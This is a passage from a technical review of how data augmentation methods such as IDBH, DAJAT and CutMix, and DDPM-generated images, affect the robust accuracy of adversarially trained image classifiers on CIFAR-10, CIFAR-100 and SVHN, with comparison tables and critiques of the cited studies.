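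Li and Spratling lacked the compute to tune IDBH for the larger WRN-34-10, so they reused the ResNet-18 settings. The strong version raised robust accuracy from 53.42% with pad-and-crop to 55.83%. The weak version with averaging reached 57.70%, but they give no averaged pad-and-crop score for this network, so the 4.28-point difference combines the effects of augmentation and averaging. The averaged model still overfit, falling to 54.10% by the end of training. Adding the weight perturbation method of Wu, Xia and Wang removed most of the overfitting and raised the best score to 58.16%.

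That is close to the 58.09% that Rebuffi and colleagues obtained with CutMix and averaging on the same architecture, using TRADES and training for twice as many epochs. Li and Spratling also list a WRN-34-10 trained with 10 million synthetic images, which scored 60.60%. Augmentation, averaging and weight perturbation together therefore closed about two-thirds of the gap between plain adversarial training and that model.

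IDBH improved robust accuracy on SVHN from 47.48% to 54.56%, but that baseline used no augmentation, not even pad-and-crop. On TinyImageNet, without retuning, it gained 1.10 points over pad-and-crop.

*Revisiting and Advancing Adversarial Training Through A Simple Baseline* (2023), a later paper by another team, used IDBH with a different training method. The best and final checkpoints had identical scores, so overfitting had disappeared. Weight averaging raised the lower of the two robust accuracy figures from 51.54% to 52.30%. Like IDBH, *AROID* (2023) is based on the idea that an augmentation's hardness should suit the network being trained, but it goes further by training a second model to choose the augmentation for each image.

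### TrivialAugment

Few published studies test TrivialAugment in adversarial training on the original images alone, and the main one is Li and Spratling's comparison. In ordinary training, TrivialAugment matched or beat earlier automatic methods on almost every task, but little of that advantage carried over to adversarial training. It raised robust accuracy on the ResNet-18 by 0.62 points without averaging and 0.07 points with it. On the smaller WRN-34-1, it lowered robust accuracy by about 3 points and, without averaging, clean accuracy from 78.37% to 73.19%.

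Some of the 3-point loss may come from Cutout rather than from TrivialAugment's random operation. Li and Spratling followed the original recipe, which adds a 16-pixel Cutout square after that operation. When they tuned Cutout separately, the WRN-34-1 did best with 8-pixel squares, which have a quarter of the area. They also did not test TrivialAugment on a larger network, where the extra capacity could make hard augmentation more useful.

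### DAJAT

Addepalli and colleagues describe augmentation as training on one kind of image and testing on another. A result from learning theory limits the test error in this situation:

test error ≤ error on augmented images + ½ · d + λ

Here d is a distance between the augmented and test images, and λ is the combined error of the best single classifier for both. More diverse augmentation reduces overfitting, which lowers the first term, but it increases d. Small networks have a larger λ. Adversarial training uses more of a network's capacity than ordinary training, so they expect small networks to gain less from augmentation.

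They also argue that the attack widens the distance between augmented and test images. Measured by FID, which is also used to compare generated images with real ones, the distance between AutoAugment images and unaugmented images rose from 37.62 before the attack to 43.75 after it. For pad-and-crop, it rose more, from 24.02 to 33.41. These results support the argument only weakly, because the attack narrowed the difference between the two methods, although AutoAugment images remained further away.

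Using AutoAugment alone lowered robust accuracy from 50.00% to 48.11% for a ResNet-18 and from 55.58% to 53.99% for a WRN-34-10. These scores are for GAMA, a gradient-based attack that gives results 0.2 to 0.3 points higher than AutoAttack in this paper.

DAJAT (Diverse Augmentation-based Joint Adversarial Training) trains on several versions of each image together, usually one with pad-and-crop and two with AutoAugment followed by pad-and-crop. It attacks each version separately and averages their TRADES losses. The two kinds of version share the whole network except for the batch normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network using batch averages and then apply a learned scale and offset. Duplicating these layers adds 0.05% to the parameters, and at test time the network uses only the pad-and-crop set.

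Sharing the normalisation layers instead of separating them lowered the WRN-34-10's robust accuracy under GAMA from 57.22% to 53.86%. With separate layers, using the AutoAugment ones at test time gave 44.45%.

A further term, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, encourages the network to make the same prediction for every version of an image:

JSD = average over versions t of KL(pₜ ‖ m)

Here pₜ is the vector of class probabilities for version t, and m is the mean of those vectors. The term is zero when all the predictions agree. It is meant to let the easier pad-and-crop version guide learning on the harder ones, but it mostly improved clean accuracy. With two AutoAugment versions on the ResNet-18, it raised clean accuracy from 85.07% to 85.99% and robust accuracy only from 51.53% to 51.71%. With one AutoAugment version, robust accuracy fell slightly, from 51.45% to 51.27%.

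To offset the computation added by the extra images, Addepalli and colleagues cut the training attack from ten steps to two and gradually raised the perturbation limit from 0 to 8/255. They also perturbed the weights during training. An epoch of DAJAT on the ResNet-18 took 219 seconds, compared with 228 for the ten-step baseline.

The comparison below is between DAJAT and a baseline of TRADES with weight perturbation and pad-and-crop. Both were trained for 200 epochs with weight averaging, and DAJAT's training attack increased from two steps to five during training. Robustness was measured with AutoAttack at 8/255.

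| Data set | Network | Baseline | DAJAT | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 51.45% | 52.50% | 1.05 |
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-34-10 | 56.17% | 57.81% | 1.64 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 25.97% | 27.69% | 1.72 |
| CIFAR-100 | WRN-34-10 | 28.68% | 31.85% | 3.17 |

Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by more than 3 points on both networks. The largest gain in robust accuracy came on Imagenette, a ten-class set of larger photographs, where a ResNet-18 improved from 56.89% to 62.31% in 110 epochs. Addepalli and colleagues conclude that augmentation helps most when there is little training data for the difficulty of the task.

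AutoAugment's share of the robust gain on CIFAR-10 is less clear. In one set of ResNet-18 runs, replacing the AutoAugment version with a second pad-and-crop version gave 51.30% robust accuracy under GAMA, compared with 51.23% with AutoAugment. With two extra versions, AutoAugment led by 0.62 points. Elsewhere the paper lists a run with two pad-and-crop versions at only 49.88%, so the contribution of the joint training procedure remains uncertain.

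### What repaired CutMix

Addepalli and colleagues also tried CutMix and MixUp besides AutoAugment. Used alone, both did badly. On a ResNet-18 under GAMA, CutMix reached 41.57% and MixUp 45.07%, compared with 50.00% for pad-and-crop. The pad-and-crop figure matches a run that the paper describes as having no weight averaging, so the CutMix and MixUp runs probably had none either. Within DAJAT, with one augmented version and no divergence term, CutMix reached 50.90% and MixUp 50.18%.

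They then moved CutMix to another team's open-source reimplementation of the DeepMind training code. A PreAct ResNet-18 trained with this code for 200 epochs reached 49.18% robust accuracy. To find out why, they undid two features of the code one at a time. Replacing its smooth activation function, Swish, with the usual ReLU reduced robust accuracy to 46.60%. Applying weight decay, which shrinks parameters towards zero during training, to the batch normalisation layers reduced it to 36.36%. Training details unrelated to the pasted patches therefore changed robust accuracy by up to 13 points.

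It is unclear whether the repaired CutMix beats pad-and-crop on this network, because the paper gives no pad-and-crop score with the new code. Combining the repaired CutMix with DAJAT raised robust accuracy further, to 51.99% with one CutMix version and 52.22% with two.

Training length may also affect how much CutMix helps. Rebuffi and colleagues gave Addepalli's team a CutMix result for a WRN-34-10 trained for 110 epochs instead of 400. It scored 57.60% under a 40-step PGD attack, 0.68 points above ordinary TRADES at 56.92%. That gain is far below the roughly 3 points Rebuffi's team had measured with weight averaging after 400 epochs, though under a different attack.

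### Which operations help, and on which data

Rebuffi and colleagues had argued that augmentations must preserve local detail to help robustness. DAJAT gained from operations that change colours, which shows that they can help if the training procedure accommodates them. Brightness and contrast changes, each used alone, lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy under GAMA by about 3.5 points, whereas Rebuffi and colleagues had found neither harmful. Removing the shears, rotations and shifts from AutoAugment raised AutoAugment's score from 48.11% to 48.80%, so the colour operations were not the only harmful ones.

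*Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions* (2024) trained a ResNet-18 on a version of CIFAR-10 in which some classes have far fewer images than others. With RandAugment restricted to a single operation, only contrast improved robustness. Solarising, equalising and automatic contrast clearly reduced it, but the full mixture still worked better with them in the pool. The researchers attribute this to diversity, in line with Li and Spratling. However, they also found that augmentation raised robustness more on uneven data than earlier work had found on balanced data.

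Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) extend the idea to hyperspectral images in *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Hyperspectral Image*. They classify land cover in remote-sensing images that record hundreds of narrow wavelength bands instead of three colours. Neighbouring bands are strongly correlated, so an attack can spread across the spectrum. They found that adversarial training then pushed errors from many classes into one dominant class, which did not happen with ordinary optical satellite images.

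One of their two remedies, AT-RA, uses RandAugment-style changes to increase spectral diversity while keeping the image spatially smooth. They report results competitive with the best existing defences on four data sets. Without either remedy, the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 under AutoAttack ranged from 27.52% on the Houston data to 77.77% on the Washington data. AT-RA offers little guidance on how strong an augmentation should be for CIFAR-10, because the images are so different and it corrects a different failure.

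## CutMix added to one million DDPM images

In their March 2021 preprint, Rebuffi and colleagues found that adding CutMix to one million DDPM images did not change the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10, which stayed at 60.73%. Used separately with the original images, CutMix adds about 3 points to this network's robust accuracy and the DDPM images add 6.29, so it would have reached about 63.8% if the gains had summed. CutMix did improve the larger WRN-70-16, from 63.58% to 64.20%. The best earlier score for a CIFAR-10 classifier trained without external data was 57.14%. Rebuffi and colleagues concluded that the two methods complement each other, but in their results the benefit depends heavily on the network, the attack limit and the data set.

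The combined runs appear only in the preprint. The group later split it into two conference papers, one on augmentation and one on generated images, and neither includes the combination. By the end of the year, the group had passed 64.20% by generating 100 million images instead.

### How they trained the combined models

Rebuffi and colleagues drew 5 million images from a DDPM trained on the CIFAR-10 training set. They labelled and scored the images with an ordinary classifier and kept the 100,000 highest-scoring images in each class. The selected images were further from the real data than the generator's unselected output, with an FID of 6.84 compared with 3.28.

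Each batch held 1,024 images, 30% of them original and the rest generated. Over 800 epochs, the network trained on each original image about 240 times and each generated image about 28 times, so CutMix had plenty of repeated images to vary. The loss was TRADES with a ten-step attack, the learning rate followed a cosine schedule down to zero, and the averaging rate τ was 0.995. Training took about 39,000 updates, the same as for the runs without added data, but processed twice as many images because the batches were larger.

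Some of these choices may have limited CutMix's performance. On the original images, CutMix did best at τ = 0.999, the longest average tried, and the preprint contains no search over τ for the combined runs. The search over mixing ratios covers only generated images without CutMix. Rebuffi and colleagues also do not specify whether CutMix pastes patches between original and generated images or only within each group.

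Published descriptions of the DDPM-only baseline disagree about how it was trained. *Doing More with Less* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021), an early workshop paper on the generated images, reports 800 epochs, as the preprint does. The later conference paper by Gowal and colleagues reports 400 epochs and an unselected set of DDPM images, yet the robust accuracies match to the hundredth of a point. The scores almost certainly come from the same trained networks, in which case one description must be wrong. If the baseline was trained for 400 epochs and the combined models for 800, the comparison would mix the effect of CutMix with that of longer training.

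### Results on CIFAR-10

Rebuffi and colleagues tested the models under the usual limit of 8/255 per pixel value and under an ℓ2 limit of 128/255, or about 0.50 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. The ℓ2 size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 would give an ℓ2 size of 1.74, so the ℓ2 attacker must make a much smaller change overall but can concentrate it on a few pixels. Robust accuracy below is under AA+MT, and every model uses weight averaging.

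| Network | Training images | Robust, 8/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Robust, ℓ2 | Clean, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | Original, pad-and-crop | 54.44% | 84.32% | 72.56% | 88.60% |
| WRN-28-10 | Original, CutMix | 57.50% | 86.22% | 76.12% | 91.35% |
| WRN-28-10 | With DDPM | 60.73% | 85.97% | 77.37% | 90.24% |
| WRN-28-10 | With DDPM and CutMix | 60.73% | 87.33% | 78.69% | 91.79% |
| WRN-70-16 | Original, pad-and-crop | 57.14% | 85.29% | 74.50% | 90.90% |
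| WRN-70-16 | Original, CutMix | 60.07% | 87.25% | 76.66% | 92.43% |
| WRN-70-16 | With DDPM | 63.58% | 86.94% | 78.31% | 90.83% |
| WRN-70-16 | With DDPM and CutMix | 64.20% | 88.54% | 80.38% | 92.41% |

Adding CutMix to the DDPM images raised clean accuracy by 1.36 to 1.60 points in all four comparisons, including the one where robust accuracy did not change.

At 8/255, CutMix raised the large network's robust accuracy by 0.62 points, about a fifth of what it gave the same network without generated images. Under the ℓ2 limit, CutMix added 1.32 points for the small network and 2.07 for the large one, nearly as much as the 2.16 points it gave the large network on the original images.

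The gain of 0.62 points amounts to 62 test images, and each score comes from the better of only two training runs. Gowal and colleagues, who followed the same protocol, report an average difference of 0.12 points between the two models of a pair over ten runs. However, they print that figure with a minus sign, which suggests that they averaged signed differences, so differences in opposite directions would cancel. Ten pad-and-crop models trained on the original images varied by 0.39 points. The gain is therefore probably real but could easily be a few tenths of a point larger or smaller.

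The full AutoAttack gives almost the same results. CutMix raised robust accuracy from 63.62% to 64.25% on the large network and from 60.73% to 60.75% on the small one. AutoAttack runs its attacks in sequence, and CutMix's gains were larger after the first stage, at 1.35 points on the large network and 0.40 on the small one. That stage is an untargeted PGD attack, which pushes an image away from its correct class without aiming at a particular wrong one. The next stage aims at specific wrong classes, and it removed about half of the large network's gain and all of the small one's. An evaluation using only untargeted PGD would therefore have overstated the benefit of CutMix.

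Adding CutMix gave a larger gain in an older set of WRN-70-16 models in the preprint's appendix, from 61.55% with DDPM images alone to 62.67% with both, a difference of 1.12 points. Rebuffi and colleagues do not explain what changed between the two sets, but the newer recipe improved the DDPM-only model by 2.03 points and the model with both by only 1.53. Some of CutMix's earlier advantage may have come from making up for a weaker recipe.

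They also trained a deeper network, WRN-106-16, with both methods. It reached 64.58%, only 0.38 points more than the WRN-70-16, and there was no DDPM-only version to compare it with.

### CIFAR-100 and SVHN

For each of these data sets, Rebuffi and colleagues trained a new DDPM on the training images and sampled a million images from it. The labels were noisier on CIFAR-100, where the classifier that assigned them was only 79.98% accurate on test images, compared with 95.68% on CIFAR-10. The scores below are robust accuracies under AA+MT at 8/255.

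| Data set and network | Pad-and-crop | CutMix | DDPM | DDPM and CutMix | Added to DDPM by CutMix (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | 28.75% | 30.50% | 31.23% | 32.85% | 1.62 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | 30.62% | 33.24% | 33.93% | 35.28% | 1.35 |
| SVHN, WRN-28-10 | 56.83% | 57.32% | 60.90% | 61.09% | 0.19 |

On CIFAR-100 the two methods did combine, and the small network benefited slightly more than the large one. CutMix raised the small network's robust accuracy by 1.62 points with the DDPM images, compared with 1.75 points on the original images alone. Under AutoAttack the gains were slightly smaller, at 1.25 points for the small network and 1.15 for the large. Clean accuracy was more than 3 points higher than with DDPM images alone on both networks, but still lower than with CutMix alone, by 2.20 points on the large network.

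The 0.19 points on SVHN are within the variation between identical runs. CutMix had done little there without generated images either.

### CutMix with external photographs

The same recipe also works with real images. Rebuffi and colleagues replaced the DDPM images with 500,000 pseudo-labelled images from 80 Million Tiny Images and again trained with and without CutMix. The preprint covers the perturbation limit of 8/255, and the conference paper on augmentation adds the ℓ2 results.

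| Attack limit and network | Robust, pad-and-crop | Robust, CutMix | Change (points) | Change in clean accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255, WRN-28-10 | 63.05% | 62.06% | −0.99 | +0.48 |
| 8/255, WRN-70-16 | 65.88% | 66.56% | +0.68 | +1.72 |
| ℓ2, WRN-28-10 | 80.08% | 80.96% | +0.88 | +0.95 |
| ℓ2, WRN-70-16 | 81.04% | 82.23% | +1.19 | +1.55 |

The results are close to those for DDPM images, except that CutMix now made the small network nearly a point worse at 8/255. It helped the large network by about two-thirds of a point at 8/255, helped both networks more under the ℓ2 limit, and raised clean accuracy in every case. The small network's drop is larger than the variation between identical runs on the original images, but it too comes from a single pair of settings.

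### The capacity explanation

Rebuffi and colleagues attribute the small network's results to its size. They argue that real extra images are more useful than augmented ones, and that a WRN-28-10 is too small to make use of both. The WRN-70-16, with more than seven times as many parameters, can also fit the harder, patched images. They describe the drop in performance with external data as expected, and note that combining CutMix with DDPM images also needs a larger network, at least at 8/255.

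Gowal and colleagues provide some theory that fits this account, although they developed it for generated images and not for CutMix. They ask when training on generated images, labelled by an ordinary classifier, can match training on unlimited real images with perfect labels. For a network of limited capacity, two conditions are enough:

- the labelling classifier is right on every realistic image;
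- the generator produces images with exactly the same probabilities as the real source.

The proof is short because the two training problems are identical under these conditions. A network of unlimited capacity needs much less than a perfect generator. The labels must still be correct, the generator must never produce adversarial examples for the labelling classifier, and every kind of realistic image must have some chance of appearing. Unrealistic images do no harm as long as realistic ones also appear, because the network can reduce its loss to zero on all of them. A network of limited capacity has to divide that capacity between realistic and unrealistic images.

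CutMix produces unrealistic images, such as a dog with a rectangle of cat pasted over it. By the same reasoning, it should hurt a small network but not a large one, and the harm should matter most when plenty of realistic images are available to use instead.

Gowal and colleagues tested the role of network capacity by treating images from a generator called BigGAN as real data. They filled 99% of the training set with blurred random images and the remaining 1% with BigGAN images from a growing number of classes. Larger networks gained more from each added class. With all ten classes, the WRN-70-16 was 17.37 points more robust than a ResNet-18. The larger network also gained more on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, at a limit of 4/255. Adding five million DDPM images raised a ResNet-152 from 44.44% to 45.30%, but a smaller ResNet-50 only from 42.57% to 42.75%.

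Within the CutMix runs, the best evidence for the explanation is the contrast between the two networks at 8/255. DDPM images improved them by 6.29 and 6.44 points, and external photographs by 8.61 and 8.74. In both cases, adding CutMix then helped only the larger network. The two differ in little besides size, so a natural interpretation is that the smaller one lacks capacity.

Other results fit the underfitting explanation less well. CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10 and should be harder for a small network to fit, yet the WRN-28-10 gained more from CutMix on CIFAR-100 than the WRN-70-16 did. With external photographs at 8/255, the small network lost robust accuracy but gained 0.48 points of clean accuracy, whereas a network that could not fit its training images would probably lose both. CutMix may instead have shifted the balance between the two accuracies, which the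 TRADES weight β controls, but the preprint has no runs that retune β for the patched images. It also doesn't report robust accuracy on the training images for these runs, which would show underfitting directly.

Another possible explanation is that CutMix helps less where the DDPM images have already helped more. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the DDPM images added more than 6 points and CutMix added at most a further 0.62. Under the ℓ2 limit, the images added 4.81 points for the small network and 3.81 for the large one, and CutMix added 1.32 and 2.07. On CIFAR-100, the images added 2.48 and 3.31 points, and CutMix added 1.62 and 1.35. SVHN is an exception, but CutMix hardly helped there to begin with.

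Rebuffi and colleagues offer a possible mechanism for this. When they trained without weight averaging, DDPM images prevented robust overfitting, but BigGAN and VDVAE images did not. On the original images, much of CutMix's benefit had come from keeping robust accuracy stable late in training, which let weight averaging work well. DDPM images already provide that stability. This explanation is compatible with the capacity explanation, and the preprint's experiments cannot separate the two because, with added data, Rebuffi and colleagues trained only two network sizes both with and without CutMix.

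### Nearest neighbours and complementarity

Before combining the methods, Rebuffi and colleagues tried to measure how the methods' pictures differ. For each method, they took 10,000 of its pictures, 10,000 CIFAR-10 training images and the 10,000 test images. They passed all of them through an image-recognition network and compressed its 124,928 activations per picture to 100 numbers. For each picture from the method, they found the closest of the other 29,999 and recorded which group it came from.

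If a method produced new images from the same distribution as CIFAR-10, each group would supply the nearest neighbour about a third of the time. The entropy of the three shares, −Σ p ln p, measures how close a method comes to this equal split. It is 0 when every neighbour comes from one group and about 1.10 when the shares are equal. The last column below gives each method's gain in robust accuracy at 8/255 for a WRN-28-10, compared with pad-and-crop on the original images.

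| Source of pictures | Nearest is a training image | Nearest is a test image | Nearest is from the same source | Entropy | Robust gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| External photographs | 30.12% | 29.20% | 40.68% | 1.09 | 8.61 |
| DDPM | 21.79% | 20.16% | 58.05% | 0.97 | 6.29 |
| BigGAN | 11.53% | 10.51% | 77.96% | 0.68 | 1.55 |
| CutMix | 84.04% | 4.45% | 11.51% | 0.53 | 3.06 |
| VDVAE | 6.71% | 5.76% | 87.53% | 0.46 | 1.07 |

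CutMix images stay close to the training set, while DDPM images are about as close to unseen test images as to training images. Unlike a DDPM image, each CutMix image starts from a specific training image, which is almost certainly among the 10,000 available as neighbours. The 84% figure therefore largely reflects how often a patched image still resembles its original.

Entropy also ranks the methods imperfectly. BigGAN scores higher than CutMix but brought half the gain. Rebuffi and colleagues note that the quality of the images and their labels also matters, and BigGAN images mostly resemble one another.

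The shares also depend on the set-up. When Gowal and colleagues repeated the analysis with features from a different network, Inception, the share of CutMix pictures nearest to a training image fell to 60.30%. The share was 67.13% for AutoAugment and 61.23% for RandAugment. With the original features but an unselected set of DDPM pictures, 31.20% were nearest to a training image and 42.41% to another DDPM picture, compared with 21.79% and 58.05% in the preprint. Keeping only the pictures that a classifier scores highest probably makes them more alike.

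Gowal and colleagues argued from these measurements that, to improve robustness, extra images should be diverse and should complement the training set, meaning that they come from the same underlying source without duplicating the training images. Augmented images inherit the diversity of the originals, but most are too close to them to complement them. The few that are far from the training set are also far from real photographs.

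They tested the idea with deliberately crude images. For each class, they fitted a Gaussian distribution to the mean and covariance of the 5,000 training images and drew 100,000 samples, which look like blurred smears of colour. Training on a mix of 80% original images and 20% Gaussian samples still raised the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 from 54.44% to 55.37%. The experiment is better evidence for the value of diversity than for that of complementarity, because the nearest neighbour of a Gaussian image was another Gaussian image 99.65% of the time. The Gaussian images are also much further from real photographs than CutMix images are.

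The argument also starts from the claim that augmentations such as Cutout, MixUp, AutoAugment and RandAugment had failed in adversarial training. Members of the same group showed that year that all four raise robust accuracy when training includes weight averaging. The list omits CutMix, the most successful augmentation they tested.

The gap looks smaller on another of Gowal and colleagues' measures. They calculated the share of test images that were the nearest test image to at least one image in a given set. This share was 45.63% for CutMix images, 49.10% for DDPM images and 52.27% for real training images. The measure ignores distance, so a test image may be counted even if the CutMix image nearest to it hardly resembles it.

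Complementarity reasonably explains why DDPM images help more than CutMix. It cannot explain why adding CutMix to those images gains 2.07 points on the large network under the ℓ2 limit but only 0.62 under the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, because the images are the same in both cases.

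## Attempts to repeat the CutMix gain in other code

Rebuffi and colleagues released their million DDPM images, and Wang and colleagues noted that by early 2023 every leading RobustBench model trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 without external data used DDPM images. CutMix was harder to reuse. In *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022), Pang, Lin and colleagues trained on the same million images but left out CutMix, saying its effectiveness "may rely on the specific implementation of parallel computing" and needed further exploration. They published no CutMix scores, so it is unclear whether CutMix failed in their code or only gave different results on different hardware. As precedent, they cited a 2021 workshop paper in which Rahul Rade and Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli had trained without CutMix.

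### Results without CutMix

Pang and colleagues were studying the training loss rather than augmentation. They argue that the usual definition of robustness forces a network to give the same class probabilities everywhere within the allowed perturbation, even where the true probabilities change, and that this costs clean accuracy. Their remedy replaces the KL divergence in TRADES with the squared error between two sets of class probabilities P and Q:

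SE(P, Q) = sum over classes k of (Pₖ − Qₖ)²

The table compares the results of Pang and colleagues with those of Rebuffi and colleagues. All the models were trained on a million DDPM images, and Pang and colleagues' scores are for a TRADES weight β of 4. The CIFAR-100 scores are for AutoAttack. Rebuffi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 scores are for AA+MT, which gives scores within about 0.1 points of AutoAttack's for these models.

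| Data set and limit | Network | Rebuffi, no CutMix | Rebuffi, CutMix | Pang, no CutMix | Pang minus Rebuffi with CutMix (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WRN-28-10 | 60.73% | 60.73% | 61.51% | +0.78 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WRN-70-16 | 63.58% | 64.20% | 63.74% | −0.46 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | WRN-28-10 | 77.37% | 78.69% | 78.10% | −0.59 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | WRN-28-10 | 30.81% | 32.06% | 31.40% | −0.66 |
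| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | WRN-70-16 | 33.49% | 34.64% | 33.65% | −0.99 |

Pang and colleagues' models beat the older models trained without CutMix in all five rows, but they beat those trained with CutMix in only one, the small network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where CutMix had not improved the older model. Their 0.78-point lead there is probably an overestimate. In a separate set of repeated runs with the same β, Pang and colleagues report a mean of 61.11% ± 0.27, which reduces the lead to 0.38 points.

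These differences do not isolate the effect of CutMix, because the loss, batch size and number of epochs also differed. Rebuffi and colleagues trained for 800 epochs with batches of 1,024 images, and Pang and colleagues for 400 epochs with batches of 512. Both recipes come to about 39,000 updates, but Rebuffi's processes 40 million images and Pang's only 20 million. Pang and colleagues cite limited computing resources and expect the longer schedule and larger batch to improve their scores. Changing the loss alone had raised the AutoAttack score of a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES on the original images from 49.14% to 49.44%. A fair test would switch CutMix on and off in one code base with everything else fixed, and Pang and colleagues published no such comparison.

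Their tests of β suggest another reason why CutMix may have seemed unnecessary. On the WRN-28-10, lowering β from 6 to 4 raised clean accuracy by 1.25 points, from 86.64% to 87.89%, and robust accuracy from 60.78% to 61.11%. CutMix had raised the same network's clean accuracy by 1.36 points without improving its robust accuracy, so a team could get nearly all of that gain by changing only β in the loss.

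### Rade's PyTorch code

In 2021, Rade published an unofficial PyTorch version of DeepMind's JAX training code on GitHub, as *imrahulr/adversarial_robustness_pytorch*. Pang and colleagues based their code on Rade's version, and much later work also builds on it.

The example command in his README uses the preprint's batch size of 1,024, with 70% of each batch drawn from the added images. It trains for 400 epochs instead of 800, which halves the number of updates to about 19,500. In the README, he describes the recipe for DDPM images as "without CutMix" and gives no reason. Anyone who follows it trains with the default augmentation and must work out the details of CutMix themselves if they want to add it.

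The README also warns that users who try to reproduce DeepMind's 2020 results should expect robust accuracy about 0.5 points below the published figures, because DeepMind used its own pseudo-labelled photographs and did not release them. That shortfall is nearly as large as the 0.62 points that CutMix added to the WRN-70-16 with DDPM images, so a comparison between a new CutMix run and a published baseline could easily miss the gain.

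Some differences between the code bases probably do no harm. Rebuffi and colleagues computed their training attack with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the size of each step, starting at 0.1 and dropping to 0.01 after five steps. They saw no significant difference with ordinary PGD and a step of 2/255. Differences in weight decay are more likely to matter. Addepalli and colleagues found that applying it to the batch normalisation layers made a CutMix model nearly 13 points worse. The preprint describes its weight decay as "global", which an implementer could reasonably take to include those layers.

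### Mixing before or after the attack

An implementation can paste the images together and then attack the result, or attack each image and then paste. Rebuffi and colleagues evidently pasted first, since the attack in their conference paper's appendix uses the mixed label.

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus*, compared the two orders directly. They trained a ResNet-20, which has about 0.27 million parameters, on the original CIFAR-10 images for 120 epochs with a seven-step attack. They do not mention weight averaging. Their scores below are for a 20-step PGD attack and for CW, which tries to raise a wrong class above the correct one, both at 8/255.

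| Augmentation | Order | Clean | PGD | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | | 74.91% | 42.13% | 40.64% |
| MixUp | Mix, then attack | 62.66% | 40.89% | 46.29% |
| MixUp | Attack, then mix | 73.98% | 39.87% | 40.31% |
| Cutout | Cut, then attack | 70.10% | 36.49% | 40.84% |
| Cutout | Attack, then cut | 69.72% | 27.61% | 28.46% |
| CutMix | Mix, then attack | 62.63% | 40.72% | 48.35% |
| CutMix | Attack, then mix | 72.15% | 40.61% | 44.14% |

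Huang and colleagues conclude that augmenting images before the attack gives more robustness than augmenting them afterwards, but lowers clean accuracy somewhat. The evidence is strong for Cutout, whose accuracy under PGD was almost 9 points lower when the attack came first. In that order, the blank square deletes part of the perturbation. When CutMix follows the attack, every pixel keeps a perturbation, but one that the attack computed for a different picture.

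For CutMix, the order changed accuracy under PGD by only 0.11 points. This is no evidence of an effect, because two of Huang and colleagues' own runs without added augmentation differ by 0.76 points (42.13% and 42.89%) with the same stated settings. Under CW, mixing first led by 4.21 points, but CW was much weaker than PGD against the CutMix models. CW is usually at least as strong as PGD, as it was for the network without added augmentation. Robustness depends on the attack that does the most damage, and by that standard the two CutMix models and the network without added augmentation are nearly equal, at 40.5% to 40.7%.

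Mixing first also cut clean accuracy by 12 points for both CutMix and MixUp, which suggests that this tiny network could not fit images that were both mixed and attacked. The order could matter more or less for a Wide ResNet trained with weight averaging and generated images, but no published experiment compares the two orders in that setting.

Huang and colleagues explain the results by splitting images into low frequencies, which carry coarse shapes, and high frequencies, which carry fine detail. They found that attacked and clean images differ mostly in the low frequencies, and that adversarially trained networks rely mainly on them. Cutout deletes some of that information, while MixUp and CutMix do nothing to encourage its use. This is hard to reconcile with Rebuffi and colleagues' view that CutMix helps because it preserves local detail such as edges and textures. Neither group tested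 its explanation by changing the frequency content of the augmented images.

### The label the attack works against

Once the images are mixed, the attack needs something to push the prediction away from. Take a picture that is three-quarters dog and one-quarter cat. An attack on the mixed label raises the loss

−0.75 · log p(dog) − 0.25 · log p(cat)

so it gains by lowering the probability of both animals. The standard TRADES attack ignores the label and works against the network's own prediction. If the network is already 90% sure of a dog, the attack mainly lowers the dog probability and may raise the cat probability, although the cat is part of the correct label.

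Rebuffi and colleagues' papers describe both attacks without comparing them, so it is unclear how much the choice matters.

### Partners, rectangles and parallel hardware

When a batch includes generated images, an implementer must also decide whether CutMix may paste patches between original and generated images. At the usual ratio of 0.3, a batch of 1,024 holds about 307 original and 717 generated images. If each image takes its patch from a random partner anywhere in the batch, about 42% of the resulting pictures combine an original image with a generated one (2 × 0.3 × 0.7), whereas none do if the code augments the two groups separately. Random pairing therefore often combines an original image that has a reliable label with a DDPM image whose label came from a classifier. No published experiment compares the two versions.

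The number of rectangles per batch is also unsettled. Yun and colleagues' CutMix code draws one rectangle for the whole batch and takes the patches from a shuffled copy of that batch. Other versions draw a new rectangle for every image. Over a long run, both produce the same mixture of patch sizes, but individual updates differ. The share λ that each image keeps is uniform between 0 and 1, so with a single rectangle, some updates use nearly intact images and others use images almost entirely replaced. The standard deviation of a batch's average λ is 0.29 with one rectangle and 0.009 with 1,024 separate rectangles.

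Training code usually splits a large batch among several processors, which can change both choices without the programmer intending it. Pang and colleagues may have had this in mind, although they do not explain their remark. If 32 processors each receive 32 images and run CutMix on their own share, one update uses 32 rectangles instead of one, and the standard deviation of the average λ falls to 0.05. Each image can also take its patch from only 31 others. Batch normalisation may change too, because the code can compute its batch averages on each processor or across all of them. How much these differences affect robust accuracy is unknown.

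### Patch size, averaging and the learning rate

The patch-size experiments used only original images. When Rebuffi and colleagues fixed the size instead of drawing it at random, the best size for CutMix with weight averaging differed from the best size without it. For Cutout, the best square was 18 pixels wide in both cases. Someone who tunes the CutMix patch size without averaging and adds averaging later may therefore end up with the wrong size. The preprint has no runs testing whether smaller patches would suit a WRN-28-10 that also trains on generated images, a setup that did poorly with CutMix at 8/255.

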